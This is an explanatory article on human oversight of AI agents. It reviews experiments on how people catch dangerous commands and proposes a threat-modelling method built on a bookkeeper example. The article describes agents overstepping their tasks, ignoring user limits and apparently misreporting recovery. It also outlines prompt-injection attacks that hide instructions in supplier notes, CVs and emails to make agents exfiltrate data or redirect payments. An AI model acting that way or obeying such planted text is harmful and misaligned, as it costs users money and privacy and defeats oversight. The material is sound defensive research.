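| User's failure | Assumed the databases were separate, relied on warnings that had already failed, and believed the agent about recovery | Trusted a small-scale test and gave the agent more access than the task needed |

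The published accounts of these incidents don't mention a permission prompt that the user approved carelessly. Lemkin and Yue both say they had given their agents clear limits, and Yue noticed the damage as it happened. Both wrongly believed that the agent would keep following an instruction, and Yue also believed that a message from her phone would stop it. A threat model that counted only inattention as user error would have missed these mistakes. A designer could have tested both beliefs before release by giving the agent a very large inbox and then telling it to stop.

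## How often do people catch a dangerous action in experiments?

Experimenters can measure people's catch rate by planting dangerous actions and counting refusals, but a company can't get this rate for its users from its logs. Results from recent experiments vary widely. Paid testers refused about one dangerous command in seven, while players of an online game refused about two in three. A catch rate also means little without the share of harmless actions that people refuse, because someone who refuses everything catches every danger but gets no work done.

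### Refusing dangerous commands

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm, because only the text on the screen had changed. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused.

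Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. This looks like habituation, but Anthropic doesn't explain how it chose when each tester would see the command. If the timing was random, answering more prompts probably caused the decline. If the command appeared after a fixed time, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts were the fastest, and they may have been careless from the start.

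The testers also had little to lose, since they weren't working on their own code and might reasonably have assumed that the test environment contained nothing valuable. Their expertise is unclear because Anthropic's text calls them "professional testers", while a chart caption quoted by Willison calls them "paid developers". Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands they refused.

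Anthropic also sells the alternative, automatic review, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The company designed the test and decided what to publish, so an independent repetition would be valuable, though this is no reason to dismiss the count. Willison readily accepts that people can't be relied on to click "OK" every few steps, but he asks for independent confirmation that automatic review has largely dealt with prompt injection.

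People did much better in a browser game described in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026). Players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock, and about 34% of the commands are threats. Over more than 40,000 runs and 409,000 decisions, the average player missed one threat in three.

About 35% of players caught every threat they saw, but some did so by refusing too much. Only 21% of all players caught every threat while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. Players blocked `rm -rf dist/`, a routine way to clear out old build files, 45% of the time. At the other extreme, 7% of players approved everything.

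Players missed some types of threat much more often than others. They missed 11.7% of the obviously destructive commands, such as one to delete the whole disk, but 35.0% of those that went beyond the agent's task, such as reading a file of passwords. They did worst on `npm run analyze`, which 64.7% approved. The command runs whatever script a project file defines under the name "analyze", and in the game that script sent data to an outside server. A log just above the prompt showed the script's contents. Across three commands of this kind, players missed 52.5%, compared with 28.4% for the other attacks meant to steal data.

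Wauters points out that the players knew they were being tested and that real threats are far rarer. They had also chosen to play a game about spotting threats, and some had probably found it through Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. A run lasted about ten decisions on average, so catching every threat usually meant catching three or four. People would probably catch a smaller share of threats in ordinary work, so the game is most useful for comparing one type of command with another.

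### Approving what nobody asked for

Yan tested 113 people without professional software backgrounds on everyday tasks. Each supervised a simulated assistant through one scripted day of email, calendar entries and a trip to the airport. The tasks required 11 of the assistant's 18 actions. The other 7 were overreach, such as reading private messages, buying a $25 lounge pass or announcing publicly that the user was travelling. Everyone saw the same plain-language descriptions, but under one of three designs:

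- **Per-action approval.** The participant decided on all 18 actions.
- **Automatic review.** A language model allowed 8 actions and referred the other 10 to the participant, including all 7 cases of overreach.
- **Standing rules.** Before the day began, the participant chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information.

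| | Per-action approval | Automatic review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average time spent, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The standing rules blocked the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than per-action approval (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than automatic review (3.2 to 25.8). After Yan corrected for multiple comparisons, only the difference from per-action approval remained statistically significant.

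Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10, so most rules left the decision until an action came up. The 35 participants faced 245 overreach actions in total. Their "never" rules blocked 31 and their "allow" rules let 15 run. The "ask" rules referred the other 199 to the participants, who approved 133. Participants therefore personally approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that ran.

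Private information is the clearest example. Every action in that category was overreach, so a "never" rule would have stopped all of it without blocking anything useful. Ten people chose "never" and 23 chose "ask". Those who chose "ask" couldn't have known in advance that every action would be overreach, and may have thought it prudent to keep the decision open.

People allowed 66.8% of the overreach they saw when an "ask" rule brought the decision back to them, compared with 40.3% under per-action approval. This gap is harder to explain. Selection may account for some of it, because the people most opposed to an action could choose "never" and would then not see the prompt. But selection doesn't explain why the rules blocked less overreach in total, since the total includes everything the "never" rules stopped. Writing a rule may have made people feel that they had already dealt with the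 risk, but this is a guess, as Yan didn't collect their reasons. Participants in all three groups reported feeling highly in control.

Under automatic review, the model referred every overreach action to the participants, who approved 46.1% of them. Better detection can't help much if the system only asks a person who approves the action. Claude Code's automatic review differs because it can block an action itself.

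Overreach isn't always dangerous, so these figures are an imperfect measure of how often people catch dangerous actions. Under per-action approval, 30 of 34 people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, and some may have welcomed the call. That group blocked 68% of the other overreach. The money and messages were imaginary. The three designs also differed in several ways at once, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of writing one's own rules. Yan later recruited extra people for the standing-rules group alone, which weakened the random assignment, but the pattern was similar among the first 94 participants, with the rules blocking 25.0 percentage points less overreach than per-action approval.

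### Dangers that the prompt doesn't show

An action can look harmless when the danger lies in an earlier step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called `report.csv` and then ask permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so a reviewer has to know where the contents came from to see the problem.

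The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned each person one of four approval screens. Each made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe actions. The first screen was a conventional prompt with a short description. The second added the exact details of the action, and the third added the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps. The fourth gave the same facts as the third but stated their combined effect in a sentence, for example that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows.

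| Screen | Unsafe actions refused | Harmless actions refused | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 seconds |
| With exact details | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| With instructions and log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| With combined effect stated | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, and the evidence that organising it better also helps is weaker. After adjustment, the last screen reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 points compared with the log, but the 95% credible interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. When a violation depended on a chain of steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe actions with either screen. Hossain and colleagues didn't register their analysis in advance and describe it as exploratory.

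The researchers also gave the volunteers correct statements, whereas a real product would have to generate them. In a separate test, their monitoring software detected 89.2% of 120 violations. The manager might therefore see a clear, well-organised screen that omits the fact she needs.

The extra care takes time. At the median speeds, forty decisions a day would take the manager about 11 minutes with the conventional prompt and 22 minutes with the last screen.

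Some attacks don't involve a permission prompt. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) asked 303 online participants to complete three tasks each with agents the researchers had secretly compromised. One agent ranked job applicants according to a hidden note in a CV, and another inflated the price of a competitor's travel option. A tutorial encouraged participants to concentrate on the task. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable.

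Among people who saw a single disclaimer at the start, 8.6% answered "yes" or "unsure". The figure was 20.0% with a reminder beside every response. With an alert that interrupted the work when the output was suspicious, it was 25.0%, so three-quarters of that group were still unaware that anything was wrong.

These rates measure how often people noticed a problem, and someone who feels that an answer is odd may still use it. Only 2.7% of participants correctly identified an attack. The comparison between warnings needs some caution, because Li and colleagues describe three groups of about 100 people but report results for groups of 183, 60 and 60.

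### Checking finished work

Users often let an agent finish and then look at what it produced. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied this with 36 people who knew at least basic Python. Each used a coding agent on six short programming tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and visibly failed the supplied checks in another two. In the remaining two, it passed the checks but contained a hidden defect. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

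Participants found and fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). Few had simply accepted the code, since in 65 of the tasks they did something beyond the compulsory check. The researchers traced where these efforts failed:

| Stage reached | Tasks out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some extra checking | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
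| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Two more participants fixed the defect by other routes, one of them by reading the code. The largest drop was between participants who checked anything at all and those who ran a check that would expose the defect. In one task, the code ignored refunds when it added up a customer's charges. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't necessarily expose this, but testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. Some participants asked the agent to check its own work, which looked like verification but didn't require them to think about what might be wrong.

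People rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the defect, so confidence was a poor guide to whether they had caught it. The researchers also looked for signs of careful oversight in eye movements, recorded with smart glasses, and in heart and breathing measures, recorded with a watch, but neither reliably distinguished people who caught a defect from those who missed it. Time spent was more informative. People averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they succeeded and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they failed, although fixing a defect itself takes time.

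A flaw in a short Python exercise is very different from an agent emailing a customer list. The catch rate also varied widely by defect, from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so a different selection of defects could have produced a very different average.

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested whether a better record of an agent's work would help people oversee it. They ran three studies of a web-browsing agent, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. In the first, participants asked the agent to compare annual passes with daily tickets for a family visiting an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six cases the agent couldn't find a child's price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed.

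The second study compared ways of summarising the agent's work. People recognised 39% of the wrong answers as wrong when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. The tasks differed between the summaries, so this comparison is only suggestive.

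For the final study, the researchers built an interface organized around requirements and assumptions, with links to the supporting evidence. Twelve participants each judged eight finished answers, four with the new interface and four with the old one, and half of the answers were wrong. Accuracy was 72.9% with the old interface and 77.1% with the new one, a difference too small to mean much with so few people. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each interface. The whole gain came from correct answers, of which participants mistakenly rejected two with the old interface and none with the new one.

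The new interface did help people find errors faster, in 230 seconds on average instead of 271. But when they accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident, averaging 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the interface's green ticks contributed to this. A tick appeared beside each requirement the agent marked as complete, even if it wasn't.

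Participants worked under favourable conditions. They had about five minutes for each answer and could search the web, and many redid the task themselves. Several said they wouldn't put in that much effort in everyday use.

### Watching an agent on manipulative websites

Oversight had a clearer benefit in an experiment on dark patterns, which are designs that manipulate users into choices they might not otherwise make, such as a box already ticked to share personal data. For *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), Tang, Chen and colleagues gave 22 people 16 tasks on websites, each containing one such design. Participants did eight tasks themselves. For the other eight, they watched a recording of OpenAI's Operator doing them, and could pause it or skip the rest if they disagreed. The researchers didn't tell them that the study was about manipulation.

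Averaged across the 16 designs, people avoided the manipulation 72% of the time when working alone and 85% when overseeing the agent. Overseers did better on ten designs, equally well on four and worse on two. They improved most on pre-selected settings, where avoidance rose from 33% to 80%. People avoided hidden terms only 20% of the time alone and 33% with the agent.

People avoided more traps when overseeing an agent than when working alone, even though they reported seeing no manipulation in 66% of the tasks they oversaw, compared with 59% of those they did alone. Their attention narrowed to whatever the agent was doing, and some never looked at the other products on a page. They avoided many of the traps by stopping the agent when it did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions.

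Participants lose nothing by skipping a recording, whereas a user who stops a real agent has to finish the task herself. Tang and colleagues also chose the agent that had performed best in their earlier tests, and it sometimes paused to ask for confirmation, so the 85% reflects the agent's caution as well as the person's. About 11 people saw each design in each condition, so the results for individual designs are rough.

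### Why do the results differ so much?

The experiments measured different things, so the figures below aren't estimates of a single catch rate:

| Experiment | Participants | What they judged | Share dangerous or wrong | Result | Did they expect problems? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | Commands from a coding agent | One command per session | 13.6% refused | Not told |
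| Wauters | Players in over 40,000 runs | Commands from a coding agent | About 34% | About two-thirds refused | Yes |
| Yan | 113 people without software backgrounds | Everyday actions | 39% of actions | 39.6% to 59.6% blocked, depending on the design | Not told |
| Hossain and colleagues | 80 volunteers | Actions with a hidden history | 50% | 45.0% to 75.8% refused, depending on the screen | Asked to act as reviewers |
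| Li and colleagues | 303 online participants | Output of compromised agents | Every task | 8.6% to 25.0% noticed, depending on the warning | General warnings only |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 Python users | Finished code | Hidden defect in a third of tasks, visible failure in another third | 39% of hidden defects fixed | Told that the checks were limited |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | 12 technology employees | Finished answers | 50% | 54% of wrong answers caught | Asked to judge correctness |
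| Tang and colleagues | 22 adults | A recorded agent on manipulative websites | Every task | 85% avoided | Not told |

Base rate could explain the gap between Anthropic's testers and the game's players. People tend to miss things that rarely appear, and the testers saw one dangerous command in a whole session, while a third of the commands in the game were threats. But a high base rate isn't enough to make people catch dangerous actions. Li and colleagues put an attack in every task, and hardly anyone noticed. In Yan's experiment, overreach made up 7 of the 10 prompts under automatic review and 7 of 18 under per-action approval, yet people blocked slightly less of it under automatic review. None of these experiments varied only the base rate.

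Expecting a problem probably matters more. The game's players were looking for threats, whereas Anthropic's testers thought they were taking part in a coding study. *Looks Fine to Me* offers some evidence from within one experiment. Participants fixed 28% of the hidden defects in the first three tasks, then 51% in the next three after learning how their earlier solutions had performed. They didn't check more often, but their checks were better targeted. Practice may also have contributed.

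People's alertness after a visible failure may not last. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain, but it suggests that a single success can be enough to restore trust.

Readable prompts help people who are already trying to judge the action, but can do little for people who have stopped reading. Hossain and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that readability helps, since they varied what the screen showed and kept the decisions comparable. The `npm run` commands and the reports of uninformative prompts that Zhong and colleagues collected also fit this explanation. Yan's non-programmers may have outperformed Anthropic's testers partly because they read descriptions such as "read private messages" instead of shell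 commands. However, Anthropic describes its planted commands as clearly dangerous, and most testers approved them anyway.

The evidence on expertise is mixed. In *Looks Fine to Me*, beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Li and colleagues found that technical professionals noticed slightly fewer attacks than other participants under all three warnings (6.8% compared with 9.6% with the disclaimer, for example). They call this an "expert's paradox", though the gaps are small. Skill may help people judge work once they examine it closely, but not make them suspect the agent that produced it.

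Time pressure can't explain why the game's players caught far more dangerous actions than Anthropic's testers, because the players were racing a clock. It may still matter within a session. Players' miss rate fell over the first few commands, then rose towards the end, when they were more tired and had less time left. Wauters can't separate the effects of tiredness and time pressure.

Stakes are the hardest factor to assess, because nobody in these experiments risked their own money, files or job. People might read more carefully when the data is theirs. One participant in *Looks Fine to Me* said the tasks felt unimportant and not worth much effort. But in the experiment with compromised agents, people rated the medical task most serious, at 4.33 out of 5, and noticed only 7.3% of the attacks in it.

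## How do you write the user into an agent's threat model, step by step?

People vary widely in how often they catch problems, so a team whose threat model relies on a user's approval needs to specify what state it assumes the user is in. The team lists every point where safety depends on the user, describes the states the user may be in, and works out what happens in each state, with and without an attacker.

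### Do published methods already cover this?

Published methods cover most of these tasks separately. In *Secure human oversight of AI*, Ditz, Lazar and colleagues (2025) come closest to a complete method. They include the person overseeing the AI system as a component in the data-flow diagram, and they list what that person needs as assets to protect: an understanding of the system, the power to intervene, control over their own actions, and the right intentions. They mention that fatigue can weaken an overseer's self-control, but because they look for threats with STRIDE, they find attacks such as stolen logins, bribery and coercion, and leave out the overseer who is simply tired.

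Methods designed for agents have similar gaps. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, argues that STRIDE needs significant additions to work for agents, and has published a framework called MAESTRO. A team following the *MAESTRO Threat Modeling Process* records which components need human approval and what it assumes about the architecture, then moves on to potential adversaries.

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts the safety method STPA to agents and considers losses that happen without an attacker. In its example, a user books an appointment to treat a sexually transmitted disease, and it clashes with a meeting. The agent moves the meeting and reveals the reason in its email to colleagues. One of the paper's remedies is to make the user confirm before the agent sends private information. The formal model treats that confirmation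 as removing the hazard, so it doesn't cover a user who confirms without reading.

The procedure below combines parts of these methods with the older ones for modelling users. Each step has a precedent, but nobody has tested the combination.

1. Draw the user and each prompt as elements of the data-flow diagram.
2. List every safeguard that needs a human act.
3. Write a user assumption for each one, with its evidence.
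4. Define the states the user may be in.
5. Cross those states with attacker capabilities, including "no attacker".
6. Trace the paths that lead to a loss.
7. Retest each safeguard with the user in the worst plausible state.
8. Assign a control, an owner and a measurement to each path that remains.

### A model that looks finished

Suppose a bookkeeper at a small firm has an agent that reads the accounts inbox, edits invoices and supplier records, and prepares payments. He approves about forty payments a week, half of them on Fridays. Each approval prompt shows the supplier's name, the amount and the invoice number. The agent can edit records without asking. The bookkeeper has also set a rule that lets payments under $500 to existing suppliers go out without a prompt.

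An attacker-only threat model for this agent might look like this:

| Threat | Who causes it | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| A forged invoice leads to a payment | Outsider who can email the firm | The user will review payments |
| Hidden instructions make the agent change a supplier's bank details | Outsider who can email the firm | The user will review payments |
| A supplier's real mailbox sends false bank details | Outsider who controls the mailbox | The user will review payments |
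| Somebody logs in as the bookkeeper | Outsider with his password | The bank's second login check |
| The bookkeeper approves a payment and later denies it | Dishonest bookkeeper | A log of approvals |

Every threat has a safeguard, so the model appears complete, but its last row treats users in the narrow way typical of such models. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a protocol for payments by agents, lists the user as one of four threat actors. That user is either curious about information they shouldn't have or malicious, for example someone who denies having consented. Neither description covers a well-meaning bookkeeper who approves the wrong payment.

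### Steps 1 and 2: draw the user and list what depends on him

The diagram should show the bookkeeper as a working part of the system, with his own inputs and outputs. Many diagrams instead show the user as a box at the edge that sends commands. STPA can already include the user as part of the system, because its controllers can be people, teams, programs or agents, according to *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025).

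The bookkeeper both uses the agent and oversees it. Ditz and colleagues describe doctors at an eye clinic who have a similar dual role with an AI system. In the diagram, one set of arrows carries tasks and standing rules from him to the agent, and another runs back to him through the prompts. The diagram should also include whatever else reaches him, such as the director's deadlines and phone calls from suppliers.

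Each prompt is an element of its own, labelled with the facts it displays. The path of a payment then looks like this:

email → agent → supplier record → draft payment → prompt (name, amount, invoice number) → bookkeeper → bank

The bank account number is in the supplier record and in the payment that reaches the bank, but not in the prompt, so the bookkeeper can't see that it has changed, however carefully he reads. The arrow from the email can carry both instructions and information, so Michael and Roesner treat them as a single "task flow".

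The team then lists the safeguards that need a human act, following the first step of Cranor's cycle. Approving prompts is the obvious one, but decisions made in advance matter as much. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* counted 15 of 21 systems that ask for approval while the agent runs and 16 that rely on limits somebody configures. The bookkeeper has five such jobs:

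- wording the agent's tasks
- setting standing rules
- approving payments
- phoning a supplier if he learns that its bank details have changed
- checking the bank statement each month

For each job, the team should record whether software enforces it. Microsoft tells teams to establish where a system requires human approval and how it enforces this. The harness won't release a payment of $500 or more until the bookkeeper clicks to approve it, but nothing forces him to make the phone call.

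A short list of possible mistakes helps at this point. *User Identification Procedures with Human Mutations* (Quamara and Viganò, 2025) studies an AI receptionist designed to check in visitors at an office building in Rome. It assumes no attacker and models four ways a visitor could depart from the expected steps: skipping an action, adding one, replacing one with another, or doing them in the wrong order. The bookkeeper could likewise skip the phone call, approve a payment twice because the screen froze, choose the wrong one of two suppliers with similar names, or phone the supplier after releasing the money.

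This list misses users who approve without reading, because they still perform every action in the right order. The user's state has to account for that.

### Step 3: write assumptions that could turn out to be false

Threat models contain many assumptions, but *The role of assumptions in STRIDE threat modeling* (2024) notes that these often get little attention. Safety engineers sometimes write down their assumptions about people. For example, *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) explains that an STPA analysis can include a model of the human operator, with assumptions about what the operator knows, intends and does with the system.

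"The user will review payments" is a poor assumption because almost any behaviour fits it. A bookkeeper who glances at a prompt for half a second has arguably reviewed the payment. A better version makes a claim that the firm can check:

| | Poor assumption | Better assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Expected act | The user will review payments | The bookkeeper refuses a payment if the supplier is unfamiliar or the amount is far from normal |
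| What he can see | Not stated | Name, amount and invoice number, but not the bank account |
| Workload | Not stated | About forty prompts a week, half of them on Fridays |
| Evidence | None | The director planted 12 wrong payments over three months. He refused 7 of 8 on quiet days and 1 of 4 at month end |
| When it is likely to fail | Not stated | At month end. It never applies to payments under the standing rule |
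| Cost if it fails | Not stated | Up to $20,000, which the firm may not get back |
| When to check again | Not stated | When the prompt, the rule or the number of payments changes |

These figures are invented, but a small firm could collect similar ones. Four planted payments are too few to give a reliable rate for month end, but they are enough to stop the firm from assuming that he catches everything.

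A good assumption about a user can be unflattering. If the firm has no tests of its own, it might write that the bookkeeper will approve most wrong payments on a busy day, and cite the low refusal rate among Anthropic's paid testers. A payment is easier to understand than a shell command, so the firm should treat that rate as a warning rather than an estimate for its own bookkeeper. If an assumption rests only on a manual's instruction to check, the evidence entry should be "none".

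### Step 4: define the user's states

An assumption about how a user behaves can hold at one time and fail at another. Thron, Ki-Aries and colleagues (2026), in *A Human Factors-Cyber-Safety Framework for Risk and Requirements in Critical Infrastructure*, point out that methods such as STRIDE rest on the assumption that human behaviour is fairly stable. The researchers model an operator who faces a flood of alarms during a suspected cyber-attack in three states: normal conditions, degraded conditions and prolonged degraded conditions. As workload and fatigue grow, the operator becomes more likely to misread an alarm and respond late. The researchers rank the states by how likely errors are, without assigning probabilities. This suits a firm with little data, though they have only illustrated the approach with a scenario and not tested it in a real workplace.

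Five states cover most of what the evidence on agents' users suggests:

| State | What the bookkeeper does | When to expect it | Evidence from other users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive | Reads each prompt and compares it with the invoice | Few payments, no deadline | Volunteers acting as reviewers refused 75.8% of unsafe actions with the clearest screen |
| Habituated | Approves without reading | After many harmless prompts | Anthropic's testers refused about 5% of dangerous commands after 50 or more prompts |
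| Rushed | Reads quickly and skips checks that take time | Month end | Li and colleagues found that users absorbed in their main task had no attention left for security |
| Absent | Never sees the action | Holidays, standing rules, bypass mode | A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in bypass mode |
| Mistaken | Pays attention but relies on a protection that doesn't exist | After an update, or after months without trouble | Summer Yue believed that a message from her phone would stop her agent |

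The mistaken state is easy to overlook because a mistaken user may be trying hard. Li and colleagues found that security warnings could make people trust an agent more, and that people with technical expertise tended to confuse good performance with security. One teacher had believed AI's work needed checking two or three times, but decided the compromised agent "was just fine".

The states are worth keeping separate because they have different remedies. A break may help a habituated user but won't correct a false belief about the software. A clearer prompt may correct that belief, though it won't help someone who never sees it. If the bookkeeper could be in two states at once, such as rushed and mistaken, the team should analyse the combination that does more harm.

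The states describe situations, not types of people, though Li and colleagues found that some users were sceptical by disposition and noticed more. Many of these users had experienced AI errors before. The firm may employ someone like this, but the agent's maker can't assume that every customer will.

### Step 5: cross the states with the attackers

In *What Are the Threats?* (2019), Sempreboni, Bella and colleagues systematically combine human behaviour with attacks. They label each person in a security ceremony as behaving normally, making an error or deliberately breaking the rules. They label each device as normal, faulty or malicious, then list every combination, adding an outside attacker where relevant. Some attacks need a software fault, a user's wrong choice and a deceptive attacker at the same time, so an analyst who assumes users always follow the rules will miss them.

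Their labels deliberately leave out why a person makes an error. For an agent's user the reason matters, because it determines the remedy, so the table below uses the five states instead:

| User state | No attacker | Outsider who can email the firm | Outsider who controls a supplier's mailbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive | Catches an odd amount | Refuses an unknown company's invoice, but can't see a changed account number | Misses the changed account unless he has read the email himself |
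| Habituated | Approves a duplicate payment | Approves a forged invoice | Approves a payment to the changed account |
| Rushed | Tells the agent to "pay everything overdue", including a bill the firm disputes | Approves a forged final demand | Reads the email but skips the phone call |
| Absent | Small duplicate payments go out under the standing rule | The agent adds the sender as a supplier, and bills under $500 go out unseen | Small payments go to the attacker |
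| Mistaken | Asks the agent to tidy up old invoices, believing that the software keeps the originals | Believes the agent has matched each bill to an order | Believes the agent has checked the new bank details |

The attentive row shows faults in the design. If a loss occurs even when the bookkeeper reads everything, the prompt or the permissions need to change. The other rows show where the firm relies on attention it may not get.

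The user's absence is dangerous only when actions go ahead without him. If a payment needs his approval while he is on holiday, it waits, and the firm may owe a late fee.

### Step 6: trace the paths to a loss

For each bad outcome in the table, the team writes down the events that lead to it, in order. Doshi and colleagues suggest starting with what each affected party values and then asking how they could lose it. The firm values its money and accurate records, suppliers value prompt payment, and customers value correct bills.

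Two of the resulting losses have no place in the attacker-only model:

- **A duplicate payment.** A supplier sends a reminder that crosses with the firm's payment. The reminder has a new reference number, so the agent enters it as a new invoice and prepares a second payment. The prompt shows a familiar name and a normal amount. It is the bookkeeper's eighteenth payment that Friday, and he approves it.
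- **Overwritten invoices.** The bookkeeper asks the agent to tidy up last year's invoices. He believes that the accounting software keeps the originals, but it doesn't. The agent merges several invoices and overwrites the amounts that customers still owe. No prompt appears, because the agent can edit records without asking.

The duplicate payment and the lost records can both happen without an attacker, if the agent misjudges its task and the user doesn't stop it. Relying on the user to review payments offers little protection against the duplicate and none against the lost records, where there is no payment to review.

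The standing rule creates a third path, this time with an attacker. An outsider sends a bill for $450. The agent adds the sender to the supplier list, which makes the sender an "existing supplier", and then pays the bill without prompting the user. The attacker-only table made this path easy to miss because it implied that somebody reviews every payment, though a careful engineer could have found it without considering the user's state.

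### Step 7: retest each safeguard in the worst plausible state

A state is plausible if the firm expects the bookkeeper to be in it at some point in an ordinary month. For each safeguard, the team picks the plausible state that weakens it most and checks whether the safeguard still prevents the loss.

The payment prompt fails when the user is habituated, because he approves whatever it shows. The phone call fails when he is rushed. The standing rule fails when he is absent, because the agent can decide who counts as an existing supplier. Even two weeks late, the monthly check of the bank statement will probably reveal a duplicate payment, which an honest supplier will refund, but it won't help against a thief who has already moved the money.

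The same test applies to more technical designs. Doshi and colleagues sort an agent's possible actions into four groups: those the software blocks, those it requires, those it allows without asking, and those the user must confirm. If separate software enforces the rules, a blocked action stays blocked even if the user isn't paying attention. Confirmation is less dependable because its value depends on the user's state, but their design limits prompts to decisions that could lead to a loss, which should slow habituation.

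A safeguard that fails the retest can stay, because the bookkeeper won't always be in his worst state. But the firm shouldn't rely on it alone to prevent a serious loss, and should return to the automation step of Cranor's cycle.

### Step 8: assign a control, an owner and a measurement

Each remaining path needs a control that works in the worst plausible state, somebody responsible for it, and a way to tell whether it works:

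| Path | Control | Owner | Measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate payment | The software holds a payment that matches another to the same supplier within three weeks, and shows both side by side to a second person | The agent's maker | Duplicates that the monthly statement reveals |
| Payment to a changed account | The software holds the first payment until a second person records a call to the supplier's old number | The firm's director | Share of planted account changes that lead to a call |
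| Overwritten invoices | The agent can add a new version but can't delete the old one | The agent's maker | Time needed to restore an invoice in a test |
| Small payments nobody sees | Only a person can add a supplier, and the standing rule has a weekly limit | The firm's director | Amount paid before anyone looked |

Each control's owner should be someone who can change it. The firm can't redesign the payment prompt and the agent's maker can't make the director answer the phone, so the two have to divide the controls between them. The bookkeeper shouldn't own a control meant to catch his own lapses. In a very small firm this may leave only the director, who can also be habituated or rushed, so the threat model also needs to state what it assumes about the director's behaviour when giving the second approval.

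Choosing a measurement is harder, because the bookkeeper's approval rate is as poor a measure of his care as it is for Claude Code's users. Planted payments test him more directly, but he may resent them. Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling*, a short guide for organisations, recommends using logs to detect misuse and anomalies instead of relying mainly on users' reports. But its misuse scenarios start from an adversary's intentions, so the firm would have to decide for itself to log duplicate payments and overwritten invoices.

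### What if the table grows too large?

This process may produce too many checks for anyone to finish. Five states and three levels of attacker make 15 situations, and testing five human safeguards in each takes 75 checks. If the director also approves payments and can be in any of the five states, the total rises to 375. Sempreboni and colleagues had the same problem. Their chart has 64 rows for one person and two devices with no attacker, and 2,048 for a Danish train ticket that involves two people, three devices and an attacker. They left ranking the rows to future work.

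A report published by the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC, 2025) found that organisations already struggle to limit the scope of threat modelling, extend it to more teams and follow up on the results. Many prefer practical techniques to rigorous processes, so a method that produces hundreds of rows would probably go unused.

The team can cut the table by asking how much harm an action could do and whether anyone could reverse it. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) uses these two properties to decide which actions an agent should block, allow or refer to a person. They can also decide how much analysis an action deserves:

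| | Easy to reverse | Hard to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| **Serious harm** | Check that someone would notice in time, even if the user were absent | Check every user state against every attacker |
| **Minor harm** | Record the action and leave it out | Add up repeated losses, and analyse the action fully if the total is serious |

The firm sets the threshold for serious harm, for instance at $5,000. A payment to a new account is serious and hard to reverse, so it gets the full analysis. A spelling mistake in a draft invoice gets one line. Overwriting invoices is also serious and hard to reverse, but it becomes easy to reverse once the software keeps old versions, so a good control can also reduce the analysis needed.

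An action should count as easy to reverse only if somebody would notice it in time and could undo it without the cooperation of whoever benefited. A bank may be able to recall a payment on the day it is made, but this doesn't help if the bookkeeper doesn't look at the statement until three weeks later.

Small losses need to be added up because an agent can repeat them quickly. If it makes ten payments of just under $500 every working day for the two weeks the bookkeeper is away, the total is nearly $50,000. The weekly limit on the standing rule keeps these payments in the "minor" row.

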